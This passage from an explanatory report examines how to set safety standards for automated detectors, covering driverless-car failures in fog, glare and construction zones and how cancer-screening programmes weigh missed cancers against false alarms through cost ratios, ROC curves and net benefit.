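A crash rate per mile also doesn't reflect the crashes people avoid by staying at home. Suppose people in a region would normally drive 10 million miles in a day, and a storm cuts this to 7.5 million. At 12 crashes per million miles, they would have 90 crashes. A taxi fleet that drove the full 10 million miles with the same crash rate would have 120.

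The British draft principles require a vehicle to adapt to road and weather conditions, and a careful driver may adapt by not setting out. A driverless taxi that stays parked in an ice storm is therefore doing what a careful driver would do. In May 2026, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026). Some of its cars had driven into flooded streets, and it had issued a recall over the fault two weeks earlier.

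### Deriving a test from what people can see

Where crash records are too thin to supply a human rate, a regulator can ask something narrower: how badly can frost, glare or darkness degrade an image before people stop recognising what is in it? Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, built a test for image-recognition software on this idea. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the software's answers either. Their example task was to decide whether a photograph showed a car. The method has six steps:

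1. Choose the changes. Hu and colleagues started from 50 standard ways of altering an image, used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to remove irrelevant ones, and kept eight. These were frost, brightness, contrast, blur, random noise, image compression and two kinds of colour change.
2. Measure the damage to each image. An existing formula estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, as a share *v*. The visual change is 1 − *v*, so 0 means no visible harm and a value near 1 means that almost nothing survives. The setting of the filter would be a poor measure, because extra brightness makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one.
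3. Show the images to people. About 2,000 online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This gave 80,000 answers for the main set of photographs, half of them for altered images.
4. Find the human limit. The researchers sorted the altered images by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this point was 0.84.
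5. State the requirement. The software's accuracy on images altered up to the human limit must be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals.
6. Test the software. If *d* is its accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the altered images, and *σ* is the uncertainty in *d*, the software passes when *d* + 1.645*σ* is zero or less. This gives 95% confidence that accuracy has not dropped.

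A companion requirement tests consistency instead of accuracy. The software must keep the same answer when the image changes, up to a human limit, which was 0.91 for frost. This check doesn't require labeled images, so a company could run it on ordinary footage from its cameras.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. For two of them, ResNet50 (a standard image-recognition network) and a stronger one called ResNeXt-101, the accuracy figures convert to these numbers of errors per 1,000 images:

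| Change | ResNet50, originals | ResNet50, altered | ResNeXt-101, originals | ResNeXt-101, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.7 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Frost | 4.3 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 4.4 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Blur | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

ResNet50's accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, but its errors roughly doubled under all four changes. People's accuracy did not fall significantly within the same limits. The table doesn't separate missed cars from false detections, which a safety test would have to do.

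That every model failed is weaker evidence than the doubled errors. For ResNet50 with random noise, *d* was 0.45 percentage points and *σ* was 0.61. With that much uncertainty, a model would have to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, which ResNet50 could not do because it was already right on 99.5% of the clean ones. Allowing a small drop, like the non-inferiority margin in a medical trial, would make the test possible to pass while keeping it meaningful.

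The method has a more basic gap, because it compares each model with itself. A program that always answered "not a car" would pass the consistency requirement perfectly, so the test has to be combined with a minimum sensitivity. The human limit may also be too lenient. The participants had a fifth of a second, and a driver who can watch a shape in the fog for several seconds will probably recognise more. The participants were also typical observers, while the strict rule refers to the best ones.

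Artificial filters also differ from real weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a filter that treats the whole picture alike cannot reproduce that. Hu and colleagues warn that their limits apply only to images similar to those they tested. On a set of low-resolution photographs, the frost limit dropped from 0.84 to 0.61. They also give two limits for brightness, 0.8 in one place and 0.87 in another. A regulator would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes from the vehicle's cameras.

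Still, the method limits "the worst conditions" to the worst in which people can still do the task. Beyond that limit it sets no requirement, so other safeguards are needed. Radar or laser sensors may detect what people cannot see, and a car without them should slow down or stop.

### Hazards that training data rarely contain

Recognising a hazard is no use unless the car acts on it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models that use camera images to plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Four were built on AI models that handle both images and language, and two on models that generate video. Driving models of these kinds lead the standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of ordinary traffic.

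The researchers took 4,273 real driving scenes with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. In each, they digitally placed a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car in the moving car's path, half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in a model's plan had to come from the object. The objects were easy to see, and an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of them.

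The models mostly kept driving when a pedestrian was standing two seconds ahead. Four of them avoided a collision and stayed on the road only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points more often than if they had ignored the pedestrian. The other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, did so 18 and 12 points more often on the same scenes. In the study's best result, on scenes from the kind of data it had trained on, Alpamayo 1.5 still produced an unsafe plan 62% of the time. A person who took one second to react and then braked at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped in time at every speed tested.

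A real car replans many times a second and might brake harder as the pedestrian got closer, so these figures probably overstate how often it would crash. The models are also research systems, not the software in commercial taxis. The Alpamayo models often described the pedestrian correctly in their written reasoning and then failed to brake. After a short period of extra training on the edited scenes, one of the weaker models learned to brake hard, even for objects it had not seen before and in unedited scenes, with almost no loss in ordinary driving.

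A company can pass a published test by training its system for the hazards the test covers. This helps with those hazards, but passing is weaker evidence of how the system will handle others. The National Academies describe a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, then lost easily to human champions after the organisers changed the track a little. The system had met the "best human" half of the strict rule only on the original track.

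### Tesla's software in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, since October 2024. FSD steers and brakes while a driver watches the road, ready to take over. It relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and added software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

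NHTSA opened the case after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility, such as glare or dust. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to a more serious stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a different defect, a failure to detect the poor visibility and warn the driver.

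In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software warned that the cameras could not see properly only immediately before the impact, or not at all. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have eliminated the effect of glare with a new way of processing camera signals. The agency did not know when the update to the warning software had reached cars, or which cars had it.

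Nine crashes in a fleet of this size don't show that the software drives worse in fog than people do. Showing that would require the number of miles it drove in fog and a human crash rate for the same roads. The crash count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying every relevant crash. But a warning just before impact is useless whatever the crash rate. By the earlier formula for the fixed-reaction driver, a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle needs about 91 metres to stop. It covers that distance in 3.3 seconds at that speed, so even an attentive driver would need the warning at least that long before impact.

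In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due on 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to notice poor visibility and alert the driver. Regulators would need these figures to set a minimum standard for each condition. The agency also asks why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requests everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It asks whether Tesla's public statements are accurate, including a post by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Advertising the system as having no limits makes it harder for drivers to know when they should take over.

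If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described a new crash in which a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was active.

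### Waymo in construction zones

Waymo has a much stronger safety record than any other driverless taxi company, but its cars have had trouble with construction zones. It began freeway rides in November 2025. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May 2026. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, some cars in the Bay Area failed to recognise the construction zone, and others entered closed lanes because the software prioritised avoiding something else.

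Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities too.

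The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in the construction zones they had entered. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The announced conditions don't include a crash rate. Waymo replied that the recent incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

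The DMV required Waymo to meet a minimum standard in one condition, even though the company's average performance was good and improving. The best argument for the DMV's decision is that the failures came back after Waymo had corrected the software. The absence of injuries is only slightly reassuring, because a few cars driving into a work zone at speed could all miss the workers by luck.

The objection to the ban is that it covers the whole freeway network, though construction closures are only a small part of it. Some passengers will now make the same journeys with human drivers. The storm example shows how a regulator can end up with such a broad ban. If the system could not tell a storm from clear weather, people could not take over only in storms, so the regulator would have to choose between letting the system drive in all weather, with 1.95 crashes per million miles, and keeping it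 off the road, with 4.4. Letting it drive would clearly mean fewer crashes overall. Whether the same is true of freeways depends on how Waymo's crash rate there compares with people's, and the DMV did not base its announcement on that comparison. The best defence of the ban is that road workers should not face a new danger for the benefit of passengers, especially when Waymo can remove the danger by fixing its software.

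Waymo could use a map to steer its cars around scheduled closures, but the map won't show a crash or a police traffic break. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that partly address this problem. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that emergency officials can electronically order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. People on the scene can then change the operating domain while the cars are driving, without relying on the cars to recognise the hazard, as long as someone sends the order in time.

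Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the federal regulator, NHTSA, plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. That certainty is achievable for a listed situation such as a stopped school bus, but it brings back the problem of training for the test.

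### Whether any system could pass everywhere

If the strict rule covers every imaginable condition, it is a permanent ban, because the list of bad conditions has no natural end and no system could pass them all. Ten features of a scene, such as light, rain, road surface and traffic, with only three levels each, give 59,049 combinations, and a regulator would need evidence for each one. No person has passed them all either. A learner who passes a driving test on a dry afternoon may legally drive home through fog.

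One reply is to limit the operating domain, so that the system has to pass only where it works. This makes the list of conditions much shorter, and it lets a taxi company start in a dry, well-mapped city. The list is still incomplete, because a map of permitted roads cannot exclude events that happen on them. Waymo's recalls have covered flooded roads, stopped school buses, gates, chains and utility poles, all of which its cars met on routes where they were already operating. Conditions inside a domain can also change, as when newer X-ray machines left Google's mammography system with the wrong threshold. Limiting the domain also leaves people to drive the hardest miles, and they may get less practice once a machine drives the easy ones.

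A car that cannot handle the conditions can usually stop safely on a quiet street, which spares the designer from having to solve every situation. But stopping in a fast lane in fog may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, and the head of NHTSA has called on driverless car companies to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. Stopping therefore needs its own standard for where a car may stop, how quickly it must move for an ambulance and how often it may block a road.

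Both replies work only if the system detects that it is in trouble. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that federal tests should require manufacturers to show that a vehicle can recognise a situation outside its normal rules, take a safe default action and let people with authority intervene. This is the most useful of the replies, because it doesn't require anyone to list every hazard in advance. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Tesla's software apparently failed to detect glare and dust, which are common and easy to foresee, and the Alpamayo models failed to brake for pedestrians they had correctly described.

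Recognizing bad conditions is also a detection task, so a system can miss hazards or raise false alarms. Suppose the system in the storm example recognizes 90% of storm miles and hands them to people, which prevents 0.36 crashes per million miles overall. In clear weather, the system has 1 crash per million miles and people have 4, so each clear mile it hands back by mistake adds risk. If it wrongly hands back 5% of clear miles, the overall rate is 1.73 crashes per million miles, still better than the 1.95 it would have without any recognition. If it wrongly hands back more than about one clear mile in eight, the extra crashes in clear weather outnumber those it prevents in storms.

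## Weighing missed hazards against false alarms

In the storm example, the two kinds of mistake are easy to compare because both cause crashes. Failing to recognise a storm adds 8 crashes per million miles (20 instead of 12), and handing over by mistake in clear weather adds 3 (4 instead of 1), so a miss is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

The two errors are harder to weigh in tumour detection because they do different kinds of harm. A missed tumour may lead to a woman's death, while a false alarm causes her an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy. Someone has to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Without that number, called the cost ratio, nobody can set a decision threshold or say which of two detectors is better.

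### The probability at which to act

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is present, C_FN the cost of missing a real hazard and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the case does harm only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting does harm only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Acting is better when its expected cost is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to

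*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

In the storm example the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 8), so the car should hand over control once the chance of a storm passes 27%. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. At that threshold, acting is still worth it even though the system will be wrong about 500 times for each time it is right.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an everyday example of the same logic, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so neither has to be stated in money. But both must be measured from the same baseline. C_FN includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, which is less than all the harm the hazard does. If a tumour would have killed the patient even after an early diagnosis,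 C_FN is much smaller than the harm of the death.

The threshold a person chooses also implies how they weigh the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at any lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% would mean he considered the two equally bad.

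Doctors can often find out more before deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and orders a test in between. A self-driving car does something similar when it slows slightly to collect more camera images.

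All of this assumes that *p* is a real probability, and a model's score often isn't. A model trained on data in which half the cases are diseased will give scores that are far too high for a screening clinic. Elkan's correction is simplest in odds (the chance of a hazard divided by the chance of none). It multiplies the model's odds by the odds of disease in the clinic, then divides by the odds of disease in the training data. If 0.6% of women at the clinic have the disease, a score of 25% becomes a probability of about 0.2%. A hospital that applied the 0.2% threshold to the uncorrected scores would recall women whose real risk was about 1 in 80,000. The correction assumes that diseased and healthy cases each look the same in the clinic as in the training data, which may not be true if the clinic uses a new X-ray machine.

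### The trade-off curve

Each threshold gives a detector one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags, or 1 minus specificity). Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve rises steeply at first, because the most suspicious cases are mostly real hazards, and then flattens as the detector flags increasingly doubtful ones.

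The best point on the curve depends on how common the hazard is as well as on the cost ratio. Lowering the threshold a little raises sensitivity by a small amount Δ*s* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*. With a base rate *b*, each case the system sees brings on average *b* × Δ*s* more hazards caught and (1 − *b*) × Δ*f* more false alarms. The change is worthwhile as long as the hazards caught, multiplied by C_FN, outweigh the false alarms, multiplied by C_FP. The threshold should therefore stop falling where the slope of the curve, Δ*s* ÷ Δ*f*, has dropped to

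((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

At a base rate of 0.6%, there are about 166 safe cases for every hazard. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should operate where the slope of the ROC curve is 166/500, or 0.33, which is well along the flat part. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the slope should be 3.3, which is on the steep part, where there are fewer alarms and more misses. If the hazard were ten times rarer, the slope would also rise about tenfold.

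*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) measured such a curve in an ordinary screening programme in the Netherlands. As they worked, 21 radiologists gave each mammogram a suspicion score from −100 to 100, and the researchers followed the women for two years. Across 40,829 readings, the radiologists flagged 2.26% and caught 5.8 cancers per 1,000. The curve predicts that flagging another 5 women per 1,000 would find only 0.14 more cancers, or about 35 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found. Flagging 5 fewer would miss 0.27 cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms for each cancer missed.

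Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists work at about the best point, because the curve bends there. But the bend reflects how the radiologists perform, not how to weigh cancers against biopsies. On these figures, the present recall rate is best for someone whose cost ratio is between roughly 18 and 35, and anyone with a higher ratio should want more recalls.

Balanced accuracy peaks where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, because the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest there. At a base rate of 0.6%, choosing that point amounts to treating a missed hazard as 166 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 9 at a base rate of 10%, and 9,999 when the hazard occurs in one case out of 10,000. Someone who tunes a detector for balanced accuracy has therefore chosen a ratio without knowing it. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* points out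 that the area under the ROC curve has a hidden weighting too.

### Two detectors

Two hypothetical detectors screen the same 100,000 cases, 600 of which are real hazards. Detector A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Detector B has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 540 | 480 |
| Hazards missed | 60 | 120 |
| False alarms | 9,940 | 2,982 |
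| Share of alarms that are real | 5.2% | 13.9% |

Detector A catches 60 more hazards than detector B but raises 6,958 more false alarms, or about 116 for each extra hazard. A is therefore better only if one missed hazard is worse than about 116 false alarms. Further testing won't settle the choice, because both detectors' error rates are already known exactly.

The same arithmetic applies when B is a person. If the best radiologist in a hospital performs like B and a machine performs like A, the machine misses half as many cancers and raises more than three times as many false alarms. "Better than the best human" has no meaning here until someone specifies how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The strict rule's third premise, that a miss is worse than a false alarm, only requires that number to be above 1. On that premise alone, a regulator might prefer a machine with 81% sensitivity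 and 50% specificity to the radiologist, although it would catch only six more cancers and raise about 46,700 more false alarms.

Sometimes the machine's maker can avoid the problem by moving the threshold. The machine can operate at any point along its curve on the graph, whereas a radiologist's record is a single point. If raising A's threshold until its sensitivity drops to 80% leaves it with fewer than 2,982 false alarms, A beats the radiologist however misses are weighed against false alarms. A regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison first.

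If the curve passes below the radiologist's point, the comparison does need a ratio. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2010), in *An Equivalent Relative Utility Metric for Evaluating Screening Mammography*, recommend reporting the break-even number, 116 here, and letting readers judge whether it is reasonable. If both systems screen similar populations, researchers can calculate it from only the number of women each one recalled and the number of cancers it found, without waiting years for the missed cancers to appear.

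In Google's NHS study, the AI caught 208 more cancers than the first reader but raised 1,000 more false alarms, so it breaks even if missing a cancer is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. That low ratio makes it a much easier case than A against B.

The break-even ratio depends on the base rate. If 1.2% of cases were hazards instead of 0.6%, A would be the better choice once a missed hazard was judged more than about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that judges a miss 100 times as bad should therefore use B for ordinary screening and A for women at twice the usual risk.

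### Net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin turned the cost ratio into a score that can rank any number of options. They start from the threshold probability *p*ₜ at which a patient would choose to act, and define

net benefit = TP ÷ *n* − (FP ÷ *n*) × (*p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ))

TP is the number of real hazards flagged, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of cases. The last factor is 1 divided by the cost ratio, and it converts false alarms into the equivalent number of hazards. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who subtracted the loss due to false positives from the profit on true positives.

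For detector A at a threshold of 0.2%, net benefit is 540/100,000 − (9,940/100,000) × (1/500), or 0.0052. Per 100,000 cases that is 520, so A is as good as an imaginary detector that catches 520 hazards and never raises a false alarm. The table gives the same score for four options at four cost ratios:

| Cost ratio (threshold) | Flag nobody | Detector B | Detector A | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
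| 4 (20%) | 0 | −266 | −1,945 | −24,250 |
| 49 (2%) | 0 | 419 | 337 | −1,429 |
| 500 (0.2%) | 0 | 474 | 520 | 401 |
| 2,000 (0.05%) | 0 | 479 | 535 | 550 |

Flagging nobody is the best option if a missed hazard is up to about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. Detector B is best from there to 116 times, detector A from 116 to about 1,490, and flagging everybody beyond that. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't show how a detector compares with flagging nobody or everybody. A detector with respectable figures can still do more harm than no detector, or less good than sending everyone for the follow-up test.

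*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) shows how weighing the two kinds of error can reverse an apparent improvement. Of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a possible sign of prostate cancer, 25 have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker would spare 25 of the men without aggressive cancer a biopsy, but it would miss three of the cancers. A urologist willing to do ten biopsies to find one such cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the number of unnecessary biopsies divided by this ratio. At a ratio of 9, it is 16.7 per 100 men for biopsying everybody and 16.4 for using the marker, so the marker is slightly worse. At a ratio of 4, the marker is clearly better, at 9.5 against 6.25.

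A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers can look up the net benefit at the threshold they prefer. The analyst only has to choose a plausible range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist who sets the lower limit at 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and the upper limit at 20%, because few patients with a higher risk would refuse a biopsy. If one model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, people with different values can agree to use it.

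The method assumes that people act on the threshold they have chosen. An anxious doctor may order a biopsy for a man whose predicted risk is below the threshold, which makes the model's real benefit smaller than the curve shows. Vickers and colleagues accept this and suggest studying what doctors do with a model. Developers of machine-learning systems now use the method too. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies it to software that screens for opioid misuse, with thresholds from 5%, where a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, to 50%, where the two count equally.

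### Limiting one kind of error

A regulator who doesn't want to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hazard can cap one error rate and minimise the other. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory in 1933. The best method ranks cases by how much more likely the evidence would be with a hazard than without one, then sets the alarm threshold so that the capped error rate just reaches its limit. Statisticians usually cap false alarms, but a safety regulator would more naturally cap misses.

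If the limit is 15% of hazards missed, only A passes. If it is 25%, both pass, and B is the better choice because it raises fewer false alarms. People can understand and audit this rule without agreeing on what a life is worth.

The limit still implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio changes with the base rate. Choosing A over B means accepting 116 false alarms for each extra hazard caught when the base rate is 0.6%, and about 1,166 when it is 0.06%. A regulator who applied the 15% limit to both hazards would be treating a miss as at least ten times worse in the rarer case, probably without intending to. The limit would also reject a detector that missed 15.1% of hazards and almost never raised a false alarm. If no other detector met the limit, it would accept one that missed 14.9% and flagged half the healthy population.

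Breast screening programmes mostly do the opposite and limit recalls. The Dutch target is under 2.5% of women, and British guidelines allow up to 7% at a first screening and 3% later. Recall rates are available within weeks, but programmes have to wait years to count the cancers they missed. All 11 sets of breast screening guidelines in the review *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* recommend tracking the recall rate. Detector A, which flags 10.5% of cases, would exceed all of these limits. Detector B, which flags 3.5%, would meet only the British limit for first screenings.

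According to the review, the evidence for such limits comes from studies that identify a point beyond which extra positive results do more harm than good. Locating that point requires deciding how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss, so these limits also depend on a ratio of the two harms.

The trial of the retinal test used minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. A would meet both minimums and B would not, however missed cases are weighed against false alarms. Such minimums make sense for a regulator who thinks a test below either figure is useless, but they don't help to choose between two tests that pass.

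### Where the cost ratio comes from

One way to estimate how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm is to look at what doctors already do. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) assumed that American radiologists were working at the best point on their ROC curve and calculated the ratio from the slope there. Their preferred estimate was 162, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 66 to 227. This method can't show whether radiologists recall too many women, because it assumes that they recall the right number. The same method gives 18 to 35 for the Dutch curve. The two countries differ in population and screening interval, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that their radiologists also have different habits.

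Under BI-RADS, the American reporting system for breast imaging, a finding with a cancer risk of 2% or less normally leads to another scan after a short interval, and a higher risk leads to a biopsy. This threshold implies that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that doctors should be slower to biopsy findings with a risk between 2% and 10%. In one hospital, about 8.8% of the findings in that group proved to be cancer, or roughly ten unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, so by the official threshold the hospital was right to biopsy the group as a whole. The paper's argument is stronger for findings near 2% than for those near 10%, and better software could separate them.

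The figures of 49 and 162 are compatible because they concern different decisions. A false alarm in screening usually means more scans, while in the BI-RADS decision it means a needle biopsy. A miss in the BI-RADS decision usually delays diagnosis by some months, because the woman comes back for another scan. A cost ratio can't be carried over from one decision to another just because the disease is the same.

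Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, surveyed 479 American women without a history of breast cancer. For each life saved, 63% would accept 500 or more false positives, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the actual number at between 30 and 200. Kerlikowske and Ernster (2000), in *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, replied that the survey had not described what a false positive can lead to. However, the 76 women in the survey who had already had a false positive were just as tolerant, which partly answers this objection.

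Saving a life is a much larger benefit than finding a cancer, but some later papers have blurred the two, apparently quoting this survey as if women would accept 500 false positives per missed cancer. If one in ten extra cancers found saved a life (an invented figure), accepting 500 false positives per life saved would mean accepting only 50 per extra cancer found, which would put detector B ahead of A.

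In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) told 250 women in England and Wales that about 3% of people with a false positive would have unnecessary surgery, then asked them to choose between hypothetical screening tests. On average, the women would accept 205 false positives, and so about six unnecessary operations, to avoid one death from ovarian cancer.

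The highest figures come from bowel screening. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 72 patients and 50 health professionals a better CT scan that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people, and kept adding false positives until they refused. Patients would accept 4,250 false positives per extra cancer and professionals 1,250. Each false positive means a colonoscopy, and the participants had been told that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. So the patients were accepting eight or nine perforations to find one more cancer, which might not be curable.

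Some participants in the study by Boone and colleagues may have traded percentages without thinking about numbers of people. As a group, they accepted 2,250 false positives for each cancer found but only 6 for each polyp, and polyps are 125 times as common as cancers in this population. The two answers were much closer in percentage points. Participants gave up 45 points of specificity for a 10-point gain in sensitivity to cancer, and 15 points for the same gain with polyps. The rest of the difference comes from the base rate. The researchers showed every choice as numbers as well as percentages, which should have helped, but a cancer risk of 0.2% is hard to picture. About a third of those who at first accepted any number of false positives changed their minds after the researchers reminded them of the harms.

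| Source of the figure | False alarms accepted | In return for | What a false alarm leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch screening practice | 18 to 35 | One cancer found | Recall |
| BI-RADS guidance | 49 | One cancer not delayed | Biopsy |
| US screening practice | 162 (66 to 227) | One cancer found | Recall |
| Women in England and Wales | 205 | One ovarian cancer death avoided | Tests, sometimes surgery |
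| US women | 500 or more (63% of them) | One life saved | Tests, sometimes biopsy |
| Health professionals | 1,250 | One bowel cancer found | Colonoscopy |
| Patients | 4,250 | One bowel cancer found | Colonoscopy |

Economists would start from the value of a statistical life. To use invented figures, if each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000. If one miss in twenty leads to a death, a miss costs $500,000 in deaths alone, or 500 times as much as a false alarm. If one miss in five leads to a death, the ratio is 2,000. With this method, doctors can measure how often a miss kills, so the public has to supply only the value of avoiding a death, whereas a survey respondent asked for the ratio directly has to guess both.

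A weakness of this method is that richer people can pay more, but a regulator can avoid that by using one value for everybody. Income also doesn't fully determine what people will pay. In Boone and colleagues' study, the patients were poorer than the professionals but were willing to pay more for a scan that found more cancers.

### Objections to pricing lives

Some people refuse to weigh missed hazards against false alarms because they think no number of false alarms outweighs a life. In the bowel study, 30 of the 122 participants would accept any number the researchers offered. This is a recognisable moral position, but a threshold set this way would flag everybody, which almost nobody wants. Any other threshold lets some hazards through to avoid some false alarms, so it implies a ratio between the two, even if nobody has written it down.

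A doctor who uses a 2% threshold need not believe that a cancer is worth 49 biopsies, so the ratio describes the doctor's choice better than the reasons for it. It is still worth calculating, because inconsistent ratios lead to avoidable deaths. On the estimates above, American radiologists find their last few cancers at about 162 false alarms each, and Dutch radiologists could find more at about 35 each. If the Americans raised their threshold slightly and the Dutch lowered theirs, then for every 162 false alarms moved from the United States to the Netherlands, one cancer would be missed and four or five more would be found. The calculation is rough, and it would be no comfort to the American woman whose cancer was missed. But it is hard to defend leaving the ratios different when they differ by accident between two hospitals or age groups in a single programme.

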